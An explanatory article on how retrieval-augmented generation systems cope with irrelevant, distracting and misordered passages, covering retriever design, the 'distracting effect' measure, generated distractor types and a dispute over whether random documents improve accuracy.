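# Robustness of retrieval-augmented generation to irrelevant, noisy and misordered documents

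## How retrieval-augmented generation works and how its context goes wrong

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search component fetches documents for each question and a language model uses them to write the answer. The name comes from *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks* (Lewis, Perez and colleagues, 2020), which joined a language model to a searchable index of Wikipedia. Without such an index, a model gives a closed-book answer, using only facts it learned in training. It is hard to correct or add to those facts or to trace an answer back to them, and the model sometimes makes things up. When the documents are kept outside the model, an operator can replace an outdated page and a reader can open the passage behind an answer. These benefits depend on the search component fetching a document that contains the answer, and on the model using that document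 rather than the others fetched with it.

### One question and three passages

*The Distracting Effect* (Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues, 2025) pairs the question "What movie has the song On the Road Again?" with several passages. The correct answer is *Honeysuckle Rose*. One passage, from an article on the song, recounts how the film's executive producer asked the country singer Willie Nelson to write something for the soundtrack. Another, written by a language model, describes a supposed popular belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, with a note that the belief is mistaken. One could also add a paragraph on Leonessa, a small town in central Italy.

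*The Power of Noise* (Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues, 2024) sets out researchers' names for these kinds of text. The article on the song supplies the gold passage, the one that a dataset marks as containing the correct answer. Other passages that contain the answer but aren't marked count as relevant. The *Smokey and the Bandit II* text is a distracting passage, which is related to the question but lacks the correct answer. The Leonessa text is a random document, picked from the corpus without regard to the question.

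### From corpus to answer

Before a retrieval-augmented generation system can answer questions, its builders choose a corpus and cut it into passages. Karpukhin, Oğuz and colleagues (2020), in *Dense Passage Retrieval for Open-Domain Question Answering*, split English Wikipedia into blocks of 100 words and put the article's title in front of each block, producing 21,015,324 passages. When a user asks a question, a retriever scores the passages against it and returns the highest-scoring ones. Many systems then run a reranker, a slower model that scores this shortlist again and reorders it. The system copies the first k passages (k is the retrieval depth) into a prompt with the question and an instruction, and a language model, called the generator, writes the answer.

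The instruction deserves more attention than it usually gets, because it can affect whether a model declines to answer. Amiraz and colleagues use two instructions. One tells the model to answer only from the documents and to output a fixed refusal if none of them contains the answer. The other asks for a single concise answer based on the passages and gives no option to decline. A model that never declines under the second instruction may just be following it.

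Retrievers come in two main families. A sparse retriever compares words. It represents the question and the passage as lists of weights, one for each word in the vocabulary and nearly all zero, and adds up the weights of the words they share. BM25, the classic sparse method, calculates the weights from corpus statistics, while newer sparse retrievers predict them with a neural network (Velev and Spitz, 2026, *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers*). Rare words get more weight, usually by the formula log(N/df), where N is the number of passages in the corpus and df is the number that contain the word (*A Reproducible Benchmark and Evidence-Retrieval Software Framework for Silicon Detector R&D Literature*, 2026). In a corpus of 21 million passages, a word found in a thousand of them gets a weight of about 10 (with natural logarithms), and a word found in half of them about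 0.7. BM25 also adjusts for how often the word occurs in the passage and for the passage's length.

This approach can miss a relevant passage that uses different words from the question. Karpukhin and colleagues cite a question about the "bad guy" in *The Lord of the Rings*, which a passage answers with the word "villain". The same problem occurs here on a smaller scale, because the question says "movie" and the gold passage says only "film", while the distracting passage contains "movies". A sparse retriever that treats singular and plural alike will find every content word of the question in the distracting passage, and all but one in the gold passage.

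A dense retriever is designed to compare texts by meaning. One neural network turns the question into a list of numbers, its embedding, and another does the same for each passage. In the system of Karpukhin and colleagues, each embedding has 768 numbers. The score is the dot product of the two embeddings, sim(q, p) = E(q) · F(p), where E encodes questions and F encodes passages. Texts with similar meanings should have similar embeddings even if they share no words, so "bad guy" can match "villain". Dense retrievers have more trouble with rare acronyms and new technical terms, which is one reason some systems combine the two families.

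### Why a similarity score measures topic

Neither kind of score measures whether a passage contains the answer. A sparse retriever cannot match the answer because the question does not contain it. The words "Honeysuckle" and "Rose" are not in the question, so they add nothing to the score, and a passage that names the right film can tie with one that names the wrong film.

A dense retriever can learn to match "what movie" with passages that name films, but that match doesn't help it find the passage about the right film. To search millions of passages quickly, the system also has to compute their embeddings before the question arrives. The same 768 numbers must therefore represent a passage for every question, and they capture its topic better than its individual facts.

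Training can reinforce this reliance on topic. Karpukhin and colleagues train their encoders to score the relevant passage above irrelevant ones, most of which are the relevant passages for other questions in the same batch. In a batch of 128 questions, each question has 127 of these. An encoder can tell a passage about Willie Nelson from one about the Dalai Lama by topic alone. They therefore get somewhat better results by adding, for each question, a passage that BM25 ranks highly but that lacks the answer. Such a passage, called a hard negative, penalises an encoder that has learned only topic.

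*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tests retrievers on pairs of texts constructed to be extreme. In one example, the question asks who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*. One text repeats the game's title three times and mentions mixed reviews, but names no publisher. The other names Ubisoft in a sentence surrounded by unrelated lines about a Nigerian town. Dense retrievers overwhelmingly favour the text without the answer in such pairs. Few real corpora contain such extreme contrasts, and on plainer pairs the better retrievers do score a text higher for containing the answer. But they also score it higher for a repeated name, an early mention and a short length, and these can outweigh the answer.

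*Beyond Relevance* (Zhang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) traces the distinction between topical relevance (whether a document is about the subject of the query) and utility (whether it helps the person who asked) to a 1971 paper by William Cooper. Retrieval research has mostly optimised for topical relevance, which is easier to label. In RAG, a language model uses the documents, so what matters is whether a passage helps the model answer correctly.

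A reranker can compare the question and each passage more closely. It is typically a cross-encoder, which takes the two as one joined text, so that each can affect how the model represents the other (*Detect, Retrieve, Comprehend*, 2022). The model must run separately on every pair at query time, which is impractical for 21 million passages but feasible for a shortlist. In *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025) rerank 25 passages. The result is still a relevance score, and a passage that looks like an answer can get a high one.

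### How the context fails

Sometimes the prompt contains no relevant passage, for example because the corpus has nothing on the song or because the gold passage ranked just below the cutoff at k. The generator then receives only irrelevant passages, including the *Smokey and the Bandit II* text. It can abstain, answer from memory, or answer with the one film the passages mention.

In other cases the context contains both the gold passage and distracting passages. The generator has to work out which passage bears on the question, and the distracting ones were retrieved because they resemble relevant ones. Distracting passages vary in how much harm they do. A passage's distracting effect is the probability that a model answers instead of abstaining when it sees that passage alone.

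Retrieved documents may also form a contradictory set, meaning that they support incompatible answers to the same question. The distracting passage in the example includes a disclaimer, so a careful reader can tell which film is correct. Without the disclaimer, the passage would simply state that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, and nothing in the two texts would settle which film is correct.

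Finally, a relevant passage can be badly placed. How much a language model uses a passage tends to depend on its position in the prompt. This position bias may cause a model to neglect a passage in the middle that it would have used at the beginning or the end. The failures can occur together, as when a gold passage is in the middle and a distracting one comes last.

### Wrong answers and abstentions

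If an answer is wrong because the prompt lacked the evidence, the fault began with the retriever or the corpus; if the evidence was there, the generator failed to use it. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) bases its analysis on this distinction and calls a context sufficient when some plausible answer can be inferred from it. A model can also abstain, i.e. decline to answer, which should be counted separately from error.

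| | Correct answer | Wrong answer | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Evidence in the prompt** | Intended result | Generator error | Generator error: evidence unused |
| **No evidence in the prompt** | Memory or luck; the documents do not support it | Retrieval failure, then a generator error | Retrieval failure, handled properly |

The wrong answer in the bottom row involves faults in both retrieval and generation. Better retrieval might have prevented it, and so might a generator that recognised the gap in its context. The generator's fault does not affect accuracy, because wrong answers and abstentions both score zero. A system that answers 70 of 100 questions correctly and declines the other 30 has the same accuracy as one that answers 70 correctly and 30 wrongly, though the second misinforms its users 30 times.

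These failures bear on honesty because readers naturally assume that an answer drawn from documents is supported by them, and may see less reason to check it than an answer from a model's memory. If the generator fills a gap from memory, or repeats the film named in a distracting passage, it implies support that the documents don't provide. This is misleading even when the answer is right. Someone who reads "Honeysuckle Rose" above two passages that never mention the film learns a fact about the song but is misled about its source. An unwarranted abstention can also mislead, since "The documents do not contain the answer" is untrue if the gold passage is in the prompt.

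### Scoring the retriever and the answer

Two measures describe what the retriever delivers. For a single question, there is a hit at k if at least one of the first k passages is relevant; the hit rate at k is the share of questions with a hit. Precision at k is the number of relevant passages among the first k, divided by k, and researchers usually average it over all questions. Suppose that the retriever returns five passages for the example question, two of them relevant:

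| Rank | Passage | Relevant | Hit at this k | Precision at this k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | *Smokey and the Bandit II* | No | 0 | 0/1 = 0% |
| 2 | Gold passage on the song | Yes | 1 | 1/2 = 50% |
| 3 | Other Willie Nelson songs in films | No | 1 | 1/3 = 33% |
| 4 | Article on the film that names the song | Yes | 1 | 2/4 = 50% |
| 5 | Leonessa | No | 1 | 2/5 = 40% |

Fetching more passages can never lower the hit rate, but it can lower precision. Neither measure reflects how misleading the irrelevant passages are, so replacing the Leonessa passage with a second one about the wrong film would leave both figures the same. The hit rate can also overstate the retriever's performance on questions that require facts from two passages, because finding either one counts as a hit.

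Hit rates from different papers are not directly comparable because the papers judge relevance differently. Karpukhin and colleagues count a passage as relevant if it contains the answer as a string of text, so a passage on Fats Waller's song "Honeysuckle Rose" would count. Amiraz and colleagues accept a passage if it includes the answer explicitly or if a separate model judges that it entails the answer. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues give a language model the question, the passage and the correct answer, and ask it to judge whether the passage is relevant.

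Scoring the generator's answer raises similar difficulties. Strict exact match requires the answer to be the same string as the reference, usually after small adjustments such as ignoring capitalization, so "The film is Honeysuckle Rose" would fail if the reference is "Honeysuckle Rose". Amiraz and colleagues use a common looser variant, which accepts any answer that contains the reference string. It would accept that sentence, but also "Smokey and the Bandit II, not Honeysuckle Rose". It can also be too strict. For their question about the first airbag in a car, the reference is "during the 1970s", so "in the 1970s" would be rejected.

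The alternative is to have a language model judge whether the answer means the same as the reference. This allows for paraphrase but adds a second model that can make mistakes, as Fayyaz and colleagues acknowledge of their own grader. Both methods compare the answer with a reference and not with the passages, so a correct answer from memory scores as well as one that the documents support.

The same question sets recur throughout this research:

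- Natural Questions: real queries to Google's search engine, with answers that annotators located in Wikipedia.
- TriviaQA: trivia questions and answers collected from the web.
- PopQA: short factual questions about people, places and works, many of them obscure.
- HotpotQA: questions on Wikipedia, many of which require facts from more than one passage.
- MuSiQue: questions composed of two to four simpler ones, each supplied with 20 snippets of text.

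## Measuring how strongly a passage misleads a model

Amiraz and colleagues devised the distracting effect to measure what precision and the hit rate do not. It scores an irrelevant passage between 0 and 1, and the score depends on the question and on the model that reads the passage.

### Computing the score

The researchers show the model one question and one irrelevant passage, with the instruction to answer only from the documents or else output a fixed refusal, NO-RESPONSE. The distracting effect of passage p for question q is

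DE(q, p) = 1 − P(NO-RESPONSE | q, p),

where P is the probability that the model gives the refusal. If a model would refuse with probability 0.56, the passage scores 0.44.

Computing this takes only one run of the model over the prompt (a forward pass). As a language model processes a text, it calculates at every position a probability for each token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. Amiraz and colleagues therefore write the refusal into the prompt, as though the model had already answered, and look up the probability that the model assigned to the refusal's first token. This takes much less computation than generating an answer and grading it. The measure is a little crude, because a model that tends to refuse in other words, such as "The passage doesn't say", will appear to be distracted.

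The score makes sense only for irrelevant passages, since a model should answer from a relevant one. The researchers therefore discard passages that contain the reference answer or entail it. They use an entailment model to check whether a passage implies the statement "the answer to {question} is {answer}". If the reference gives the length of the Amazon as 6,400 km, this check can catch a passage that gives it in miles. A passage with a correct answer that the dataset doesn't list can still pass both checks and count as distracting.

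### What the score leaves out

A model can answer without having been misled. If it remembers *Honeysuckle Rose* and ignores the instruction to use only the documents, it will answer correctly even when it sees only the Leonessa paragraph, and that paragraph will get a high score. Amiraz and colleagues reply that they use the score to rank passages for the same question, and that memory should raise the scores of all those passages alike. This supports the ranking but not their fixed thresholds, which class a passage as a hard distractor above 0.8 and a weak one below 0.2, whatever the question.

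*MisleadQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) tested six open-weight models of 8 to 32 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions with an "insufficient information" option, and analysed only the questions that each model had answered correctly without documents. One kind of context was true but did not apply, such as California's minimum wage a year after the date in the question. When given such context and told to use only what applied and otherwise abstain, the models abstained in 77.9% of cases, chose the wrong answer that the context suggested in 15.1%, and gave the right answer in 7.0%. A score based on abstention would count all of the roughly 22% of cases without abstention as distraction, though the models were right in about a third of them. That proportion of right answers would be smaller on questions that the models can't answer from memory.

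The score also depends on the model's tendency to abstain. Falcon-3-3B often fails to follow the instruction to abstain, so most of its scores are close to 1 and reflect the model's behavior more than the passages.

Testing a passage alone is convenient because no other text affects the result, but a generator usually reads several passages together. *Sieve and Sage* (2026) suggests that this makes a difference. GPT-4o was almost always right when it classified the relationship between a gold document and one other document, which was either neutral or a constructed distractor. Its accuracy fell significantly when it received the full set of five documents. Classifying documents is a different task from answering a question, but a model that recognizes a distractor on its own may still miss it in a group.

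Trappolini, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* that the calculation requires the model's output probabilities, but some commercial services return only text. Users of those services could instead run the same prompt many times and count the refusals, but this would cost much more.

### Finding and writing distracting passages

The simplest way to find a potentially misleading passage is to remove the relevant passages from the retriever's results and keep the highest-ranked one that remains. This may yield little if the corpus is small or has only one document on the subject. Amiraz and colleagues add two other methods.

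Answer-skewed retrieval looks for passages that are close to the question but far from its answer. It needs the reference answer a and a dense retriever, with question encoder E and passage encoder F. It replaces the question's embedding E(q) with

E(q) − λF(a).

With a dot-product score, a passage p now gets E(q) · F(p) − λF(a) · F(p), which is its ordinary score minus a penalty for resembling the answer. The number λ sets the size of the penalty. At λ = 0.5 the method returned almost the same passages as the ordinary retriever. At λ = 2 it strayed so far from the subject that the average distracting effect was only 0.08, so the researchers settled on λ = 1. (They also tried removing only the part of the question's embedding that points in the answer's direction, with similar results.)

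In the other method, a language model (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) writes four types of passage. The researchers' conference poster illustrates them with a question about the length of the Amazon, whose reference answer is 6,400 km.

| Type | Content | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Related topic | A neighbouring subject, without the answer | The Nile, the only longer river, reaches 6,650 km |
| Hypothetical | A different answer that holds in another situation or period | In the past, the Amazon was no longer than 500 km |
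| Negated | A wrong answer, marked as wrong | A man wrote, mistakenly, that the Amazon is 8,000 km long |
| Modal | A wrong answer, marked as uncertain | A woman estimates that the Amazon is 5,100 km long |

None of these passages states a wrong answer to the question outright. A careful reader could dismiss all of them, so they are a fair test of whether a model reads carefully.

Ordinary retrieval followed by reranking produced some of the most distracting passages in all four question sets tested. Among the generated types, modal passages had the highest average score and related-topic passages the lowest, but the most distracting type varied from question to question. On Natural Questions with Llama-3.1-8B, Amiraz and colleagues compared eight passages for each question, one from each version of their methods. The reranked passage had the highest score, or tied for it, on 49.9% of questions,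 but it had the highest score alone on only 5.5%. Negated passages had the highest score alone on 10.4% and modal passages on 10.0%. A test or training set built only from retrieved passages would therefore miss some of the texts that mislead a model most.

Retrieved passages misled the models much more than generated related-topic passages did, although both are on related topics, probably because the retrieved ones match more of the question's details. For the question of when the cartoon *One Piece* first aired on Cartoon Network (April 2005), the retriever and reranker found a passage from the correct article that names the correct channel and gives a full date, September 29, 2007, which is when a later dubbed version began. This passage scored 1.00 for all seven models in the study.

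### Why better retrievers return worse distractors

With every retrieval method they tried, Amiraz and colleagues found that the higher an irrelevant passage ranked among the first 20 results, the more it distracted the models on average. The *One Piece* passage helps to explain this pattern. Reranking made the irrelevant passages near the top even more distracting.

The strength of the retriever has a similar effect. In *Long-Context LLMs Meet RAG*, Jin, Yoon and colleagues (2024) gave three models one gold passage and a growing number of irrelevant passages from one of four sources: the dense retrievers e5 and Contriever, BM25, and random sampling. The gold passage stayed the same, so any difference between sources had to come from the irrelevant passages. Accuracy generally fell as the number of irrelevant passages grew, and the models did worse with passages from e5, the strongest of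 the retrievers on Natural Questions, than with those from BM25 or random sampling. Gemini 1.5 Pro, the strongest of the three models, did well with random passages but not with retrieved ones.

This is probably because of how retrievers select passages. They rank them by signs that they might answer the question, such as the right names and subject, or a date where the question asks for one. A strong retriever filters out the crude errors that a weak one makes and that the generator can easily ignore, so any irrelevant passage it still ranks highly has most of the signs of a relevant one. The generator relies on many of the same signs, so it is prone to the same mistakes.

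The results of Jin and colleagues mean that a test with random or poorly matched distractors will make a generator look more robust than it will be with a good retriever. They don't justify using a weak retriever, because the experiment supplies the gold passage in every case and so removes a strong retriever's main advantage, which is finding relevant passages more often. In the same researchers' ordinary retrieval tests on Natural Questions, e5 placed a relevant passage among the first 40 for 90% of questions, compared with 73% for BM25.

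### Adding the gold passage

Amiraz and colleagues tested whether the distracting effect predicts harm when the answer is available, as well as behaviour on lone irrelevant passages. They gave seven models questions from Natural Questions with the gold passage alone, with the gold passage and a weak distractor, and with the gold passage and a hard distractor. They averaged the results over both passage orders because, as Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues found, the position of a distracting passage affects how much harm it does. The table gives the percentage of answers that contain the reference string.

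| Model | Gold only | With weak distractor | With hard distractor | Loss with hard distractor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 82.6 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 11.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.6 | 80.1 | 73.9 | 6.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 81.1 | 80.1 | 75.2 | 5.9 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 78.5 | 74.1 | 67.1 | 11.4 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 84.1 | 81.5 | 73.3 | 10.8 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 80.9 | 75.5 | 69.4 | 11.5 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 82.4 | 80.4 | 73.7 | 8.7 |

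Every model lost more accuracy with a hard distractor than with a weak one, so a score measured on a passage alone also predicts the passage's effect in a prompt that contains the answer. Larger models lost less, but Llama-3.3-70B, which has more than 20 times as many parameters as Llama-3.2-3B, still lost about one in 14 of its correct answers when given a single hard distractor.

The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage illustrates such a loss. When Falcon-3-3B read the gold passage followed by this one, it answered "Smokey and the Bandit II", although the passage twice describes the claim as a misconception. When a passage on other Willie Nelson songs in films replaced the misleading one, the model answered correctly. The prompt offered no way to decline, so the model had to pick a film, but the gold passage contained the correct one.

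Trappolini and colleagues repeated the comparison with four distractors instead of one, on a partly different set of six models. Accuracy on Natural Questions was 5 to 9 points lower when the relevant passage appeared with four hard distractors rather than four weak ones. It fell from 90.3% to 83.5% for Llama-3.3-70B and from 87.8% to 78.7% for Qwen-2.5-7B. These percentages aren't directly comparable with those in the table, because here a language model judged the answers and the prompt allowed the generator to abstain.

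They also estimated how much a system could gain by avoiding hard distractors. A perfect selector, given the relevance of every passage, chose five of the 25 retrieved for each question. In one version it filled the remaining places with the irrelevant passages that the retriever had ranked highest, and in the other with the least distracting ones. Between the first version and the second, Llama-3.3-70B's wrong answers fell from 9.5% to 3.0%, while its correct answers rose only from 78.4% to 80.2%, averaged over five question sets, one of them biomedical. Most of the gain thus came from the model abstaining on questions it had previously answered wrongly. This is partly a result of the design, because the least distracting passages were those on which the same model had already tended to abstain. No real system has such a selector, so the figures are best read as an upper limit.

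In tests by Wang and colleagues, the gold passage protected the models much better. When the models had no instruction on how to use the context, a true statement that did not apply to the question led them to the wrong answer in 29.3% of cases on its own, but in only 0.9% when the gold statement was also present. A false statement worded as if it applied misled them in 75.4% of cases on its own and in 21.0% alongside the gold statement, although the false and gold statements contradict each other.

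The difference between 0.9% and the losses in the table is probably due to how easy the texts were to tell apart. Wang and colleagues used single sentences that state their year, place or subject explicitly, multiple-choice options, and questions to which the models already knew the answers. A retrieved paragraph about a later version of *One Piece* gives a model far less help in recognising the mismatch. Even with explicit statements, when asked separately whether each one applied to the question, the models correctly rejected only 62.4% of those that did not. Even on questions where a model had rejected the statement, it still chose the wrong answer that the statement supported 20.3% of the time.

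### How far models agree

Amiraz and colleagues argue that the distracting effect depends largely on the passage and little on the model. Some of their own examples support this and others don't. The table shows the scores of four passages, two for the question about "On the Road Again" and two for the question of when a car first had an airbag (reference answer: "during the 1970s"). One of the airbag passages names the 1987 Porsche 944 Turbo as the first car with driver and passenger airbags as standard, and the other covers patents from the early 1950s.

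| Model | *Smokey and the Bandit II* | Other Nelson songs | 1987 Porsche | Airbag patents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.97 | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.69 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.31 | 0.03 | 0.34 | 0.02 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Falcon-3-3B | 1.00 | 0.34 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Falcon-3-7B | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.44 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |

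The *Smokey and the Bandit II* passage scores from 0.04 to 1.00 across the seven models. It is a hard distractor for the three smallest models, a weak one for the largest, and neither for the rest. But it scores as more distracting than the passage on other Nelson songs with every model.

The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's correlation, which compares only the order in which two models rank the passages. It equals 1 if the orders are identical and is near 0 if they are unrelated. A large difference between two models' scores, such as 0.04 versus 1.00, does not necessarily lower it. The correlation between pairs of models ranged from 0.47 to 0.76. The researchers call this strong, but with a correlation of 0.47, two models can still rank many pairs of passages in opposite orders. The airbag passages include one such reversal. For Llama-3.2-3B, the patents are more distracting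 than the Porsche, whereas for Qwen-2.5-7B, the Porsche has the maximum score and the patents score zero.

A builder can therefore use one model's scores to collect candidate distractors for another, but should score them again on the second model and recheck the thresholds in particular. Smaller models are more easily distracted on average, so many passages that are hard for a 3B model may be harmless to a 70B one.

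### Longer contexts and other tasks

Much of the later work uses other measures. In *The First Drop of Ink*, Gao, Chen and Huang (2026) ask what happens when a long prompt contains many distractors. They filled contexts of up to 128,000 tokens with one gold passage and other passages of 100 to 150 tokens each, and varied the share that were hard. They call a passage hard if BM25 retrieved it for the question and a language model confirmed that it lacked the answer, rather than if it scored above 0.8. The rest of the context was either random Wikipedia passages or a repeated filler text about grass and sky.

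Accuracy fell steeply as the share of hard distractors rose from zero to 10%, and only slightly after that. For Qwen2.5-7B on Natural Questions, with filler text and the longest context, the first 10% accounted for 58% of the total loss. If every hard distractor did equal damage, the figure would be 10%. The pattern appeared in most of the combinations tested, including with the much larger Qwen3-Next-80B and on the multi-passage questions of HotpotQA. At the longest context length, however, 10% is about 100 passages, so we can infer little from this result about the effect of the first two or three.

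Gao and colleagues explain the curve by the way a model divides its attention, the weight it gives to each part of the text when it produces the next token. The weights add up to 1, so whatever the distractors receive is lost to the gold passage. If p is the share of distractors that are hard, the weight on the gold passage is

α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c),

where a is the total pull that the distractors would have if all were weak, b is their pull if all were hard, and c is the pull of the rest of the prompt. In a long context a and b are much larger than the other terms, and the weight falls roughly in proportion to 1 / (1 + p(b/a − 1)). Take a hard distractor with 55 times the pull of a weak one, a ratio within the range that they plot. When 10% of the distractors are hard, the gold passage keeps about 16% of its original weight. When all of them are, it keeps about 2%. Most of the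 damage is done by then because the first hard distractors compete with weak text, while later ones compete mainly with other hard distractors. The formula describes attention and not accuracy, and the step from one to the other rests on earlier findings that the two are strongly correlated.

There is less evidence on the newest systems. The largest model that either Amiraz and colleagues or Trappolini and colleagues scored is Llama-3.3-70B, released in 2024, and Wang and colleagues switched off the reasoning mode of the Qwen3 models they tested. They say that larger proprietary models and models that reason before answering still need to be tested.

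Tasks other than short factual questions need a different definition of a distractor. The distracting effect assumes that a model should refuse to answer when given an irrelevant passage, but a model given a self-contained problem should solve it whatever else is in the prompt. For such problems, *Lost in the Noise* (2026) uses a language model to write a long document that matches the problem's topic and style and makes it harder without changing the correct answer. Because the model isn't expected to refuse, the harm has to be measured as a loss of accuracy rather than by the probability of refusal.

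## Testing with unrelated documents and whether they help or hurt

In 2024, *The Power of Noise* reported that adding random documents to the prompt could raise accuracy, in some settings by about 35%. This was surprising because such documents have little in common with the question, so one would expect a model to ignore them or to lose some accuracy because the prompt is longer. Mazuryk, Dolmans and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiments in *The Powerless Noise* and got much the same numbers, but the benefit largely disappeared when they changed the prompt and the limit on answer length. The dispute shows that the result of a noise test can be reproducible and still misleading if it depends on settings like these.

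### The original claim

The 2024 experiments used Natural Questions and four small models: Llama-2-7B, MPT-7B, Falcon-7B and Phi-2. The researchers quantised the models to 4 bits per weight to save memory. They prompted each model to extract an answer of at most five tokens from one of the documents, or to reply NO-RES if none contained an answer. They sent the prompt as raw text, without the chat template (the markers that set off instructions, user messages and replies in a chat model's training). They cut every output off at 15 tokens and counted it as correct if it contained a reference answer as a string.

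In one set of tests, the prompt held the gold passage and a varying number of random Wikipedia passages. The results differed considerably between models, even with the gold passage in the best position, right before the question. MPT's score rose from 21.5% with the gold passage alone to 29.3% with four random passages added. Llama2's score dropped from 56.4% to 48.6% with one random passage, recovered as more were added, and peaked at 58.6% with 14. Phi-2's score rose by less than two points and then fell back, while Falcon's only fell. When the gold passage came first, furthest from the question, random passages hurt every model except MPT.

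The 35% figure comes from a more realistic test, in which Llama2 received passages from a retriever, relevant or not, along with random ones. With four retrieved passages, it answered 18.7% of questions correctly. Adding 15 random passages raised this to 25.3%, a gain of 6.6 percentage points, or about 35% in relative terms. Reddit posts (27.9%) worked better than Wikipedia passages, and even strings of random words helped (26.3%). *The Power of Noise* concluded that a system did best when it retrieved three to five documents and filled the rest of the context with random ones.

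The low starting scores deserve more attention than the gain, because missing evidence doesn't fully explain them. The answer string appeared in the first four retrieved passages for 47.8% of questions, but Llama2's accuracy was only 18.7%. MPT answered nearly four in five questions wrong even when given the gold passage.

The researchers' tentative explanation involved the model's attention weights. The entropy of those weights,

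H = −Σ aᵢ log aᵢ,

where aᵢ is the weight on token i, is low when a few tokens take nearly all the weight and high when many tokens share it. Earlier work had linked extremely low entropy, or entropy collapse, to degenerate outputs. Random passages roughly tripled the entropy, so perhaps they kept the model out of that state. But weight shared equally among n tokens has an entropy of log n, so entropy tends to rise in any longer prompt, whether or not the model was near collapse. Distracting passages also lengthen the prompt, and they lower accuracy.

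### Repeating the experiment

Mazuryk and colleagues began with the original setup, using Llama2 and MPT. With the gold passage nearest the question, Llama2 scored 56.5% on that passage alone and 58.7% with 14 random passages added. MPT rose from 18.1% to 26.8% with six random passages, but the same MPT prompt without random passages scored 21.7% in another of their experiments, so part of the gain may be variation between runs. The realistic test also showed the same pattern as before, with Llama2 rising from 18.7% to 26.1%.

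The researchers next tested whether quantisation, which can distort attention weights, caused the gains. At 16-bit precision, MPT's accuracy still rose from 17.5% to 28.1% with six random passages, and they concluded that quantisation was not the main cause. This is convincing for MPT but less so for Llama2, whose small gain disappeared at 16 bits. Its accuracy fell from 60.9% to 53.6% with 14 random passages in one 16-bit run, and stayed at about 61% in another.

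Results with newer models were clearer. With the original prompt and output limit, adding 14 random passages lowered scores from 75.9% to 72.4% for Mistral-7B, from 71.3% to 68.6% for Falcon3-7B and from 59.6% to 52.3% for Qwen2.5-7B. Llama-3-8B, however, seemed to benefit greatly from random passages, scoring 14.6% with the gold passage alone and 68.7% with 12 random passages added.

The researchers read Llama3's outputs and found that 73.6% were placeholder text, such as a row of underscores followed by "(extract max 5 tokens)". Of these, 98.5% were wrong. Llama3 was apparently continuing the prompt as if it were a blank form. Putting many documents before the question may have made an actual answer a more likely continuation.

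### How formatting errors create a gain

The arithmetic behind such a result is simple. If a formatting fault spoils a share f of the outputs, and the model is right on a share a of the rest, then

measured accuracy = (1 − f) × a.

Suppose that random documents lower a from 85% to 83% but also reduce f from 30% to 10%. Measured accuracy then rises by about 15 points, from 59.5% to 74.7%, even though the documents make the model slightly worse at finding the answer. The gain appears because the fault occurs mainly with the short prompt used as the baseline.

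Mazuryk and colleagues changed the setup one step at a time to find the faults. The table shows accuracy at 16-bit precision, with the gold passage nearest the question.

| Setup | Llama2, gold only | Llama2, 14 random added | Llama3, gold only | Llama3, 14 random added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt as raw text, 15 tokens | 60.9 | 61.0 | 14.6 | 67.9 |
| Chat template added | 9.1 | 22.9 | 67.5 | 35.2 |
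| Output limit raised to 100 tokens | 54.7 | 68.9 | 77.7 | 80.8 |
| NO-RES option and five-token rule removed | 81.3 | 78.9 | 87.0 | 85.1 |

Depending on the setup, the same 14 documents appear to help Llama3 by 53 points, hurt it by 32, help it by 3 or hurt it by 2. Only the setup in the last row comes close to measuring how well the models find an answer among unrelated text.

The second row shows the effect of a 15-token output limit on a chat model. With its template, such a model tends to introduce its answer, and the introduction uses up the limit. When asked where the surname Mora comes from, one model began by saying that the answer was in a certain document and was cut off in the middle of the document's title. Truncation accounted for 46.0% of Llama3's errors with the gold passage alone and 73.6% with 14 random passages, or about 15% and 48% of all its outputs. Because truncation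 affected the long prompt more often, harmless documents looked very damaging. A bad output limit can therefore bias a noise test in either direction.

An early warning came from some of the researchers who made the original claim. In *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy*, Cuconasu, Trappolini and colleagues (2024) tested Llama-2-7B-Chat on retrieved passages from Natural Questions, again with a NO-RES option and a limit of 15 tokens. The model scored between 16% and 22% without its template, and between 0.5% and 3.4% with it. On TriviaQA, with a limit of 50 tokens, the template still lowered the score but by a smaller proportion, so the 15-token limit was probably not the only problem.

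Another factor was the NO-RES option. With the template and 100 tokens, 51.7% of Llama2's wrong outputs on the gold passage alone contained NO-RES, although the answer was always in the prompt. Some of these outputs also gave an answer. Asked who the yellow rose of Texas is named after, the model wrote "Emily Morgan" and then NO-RES. The gold passage names Emily D. West and adds that she was also known as Emily Morgan. String matching marked the output wrong because the reference answer is "Emily D. West", and would have done so even without the NO-RES.

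Removing the option to decline suits a test in which every prompt contains the gold passage, because declining is then always a mistake. It would be a poor choice for a working system, which needs a way to report missing evidence. Counting refusals separately would have revealed the problem without changing what the model was allowed to do.

### What remains of the effect

With the last prompt in the table, adding 14 random passages lowered the five models' accuracy by 0.2 to 2.6 points. A second revised prompt asked for a short answer and told the model to reply "Unsure about answer" if it was not sure. Four of the models again lost accuracy, but Qwen2.5 rose from 76.1% to 78.4%. It stayed at about 87% with the prompt that offered no way to decline, so the random passages may only have made it less likely to reply that it was unsure. Mazuryk and colleagues do not break down its errors under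 this prompt, so a small real benefit for this model remains possible.

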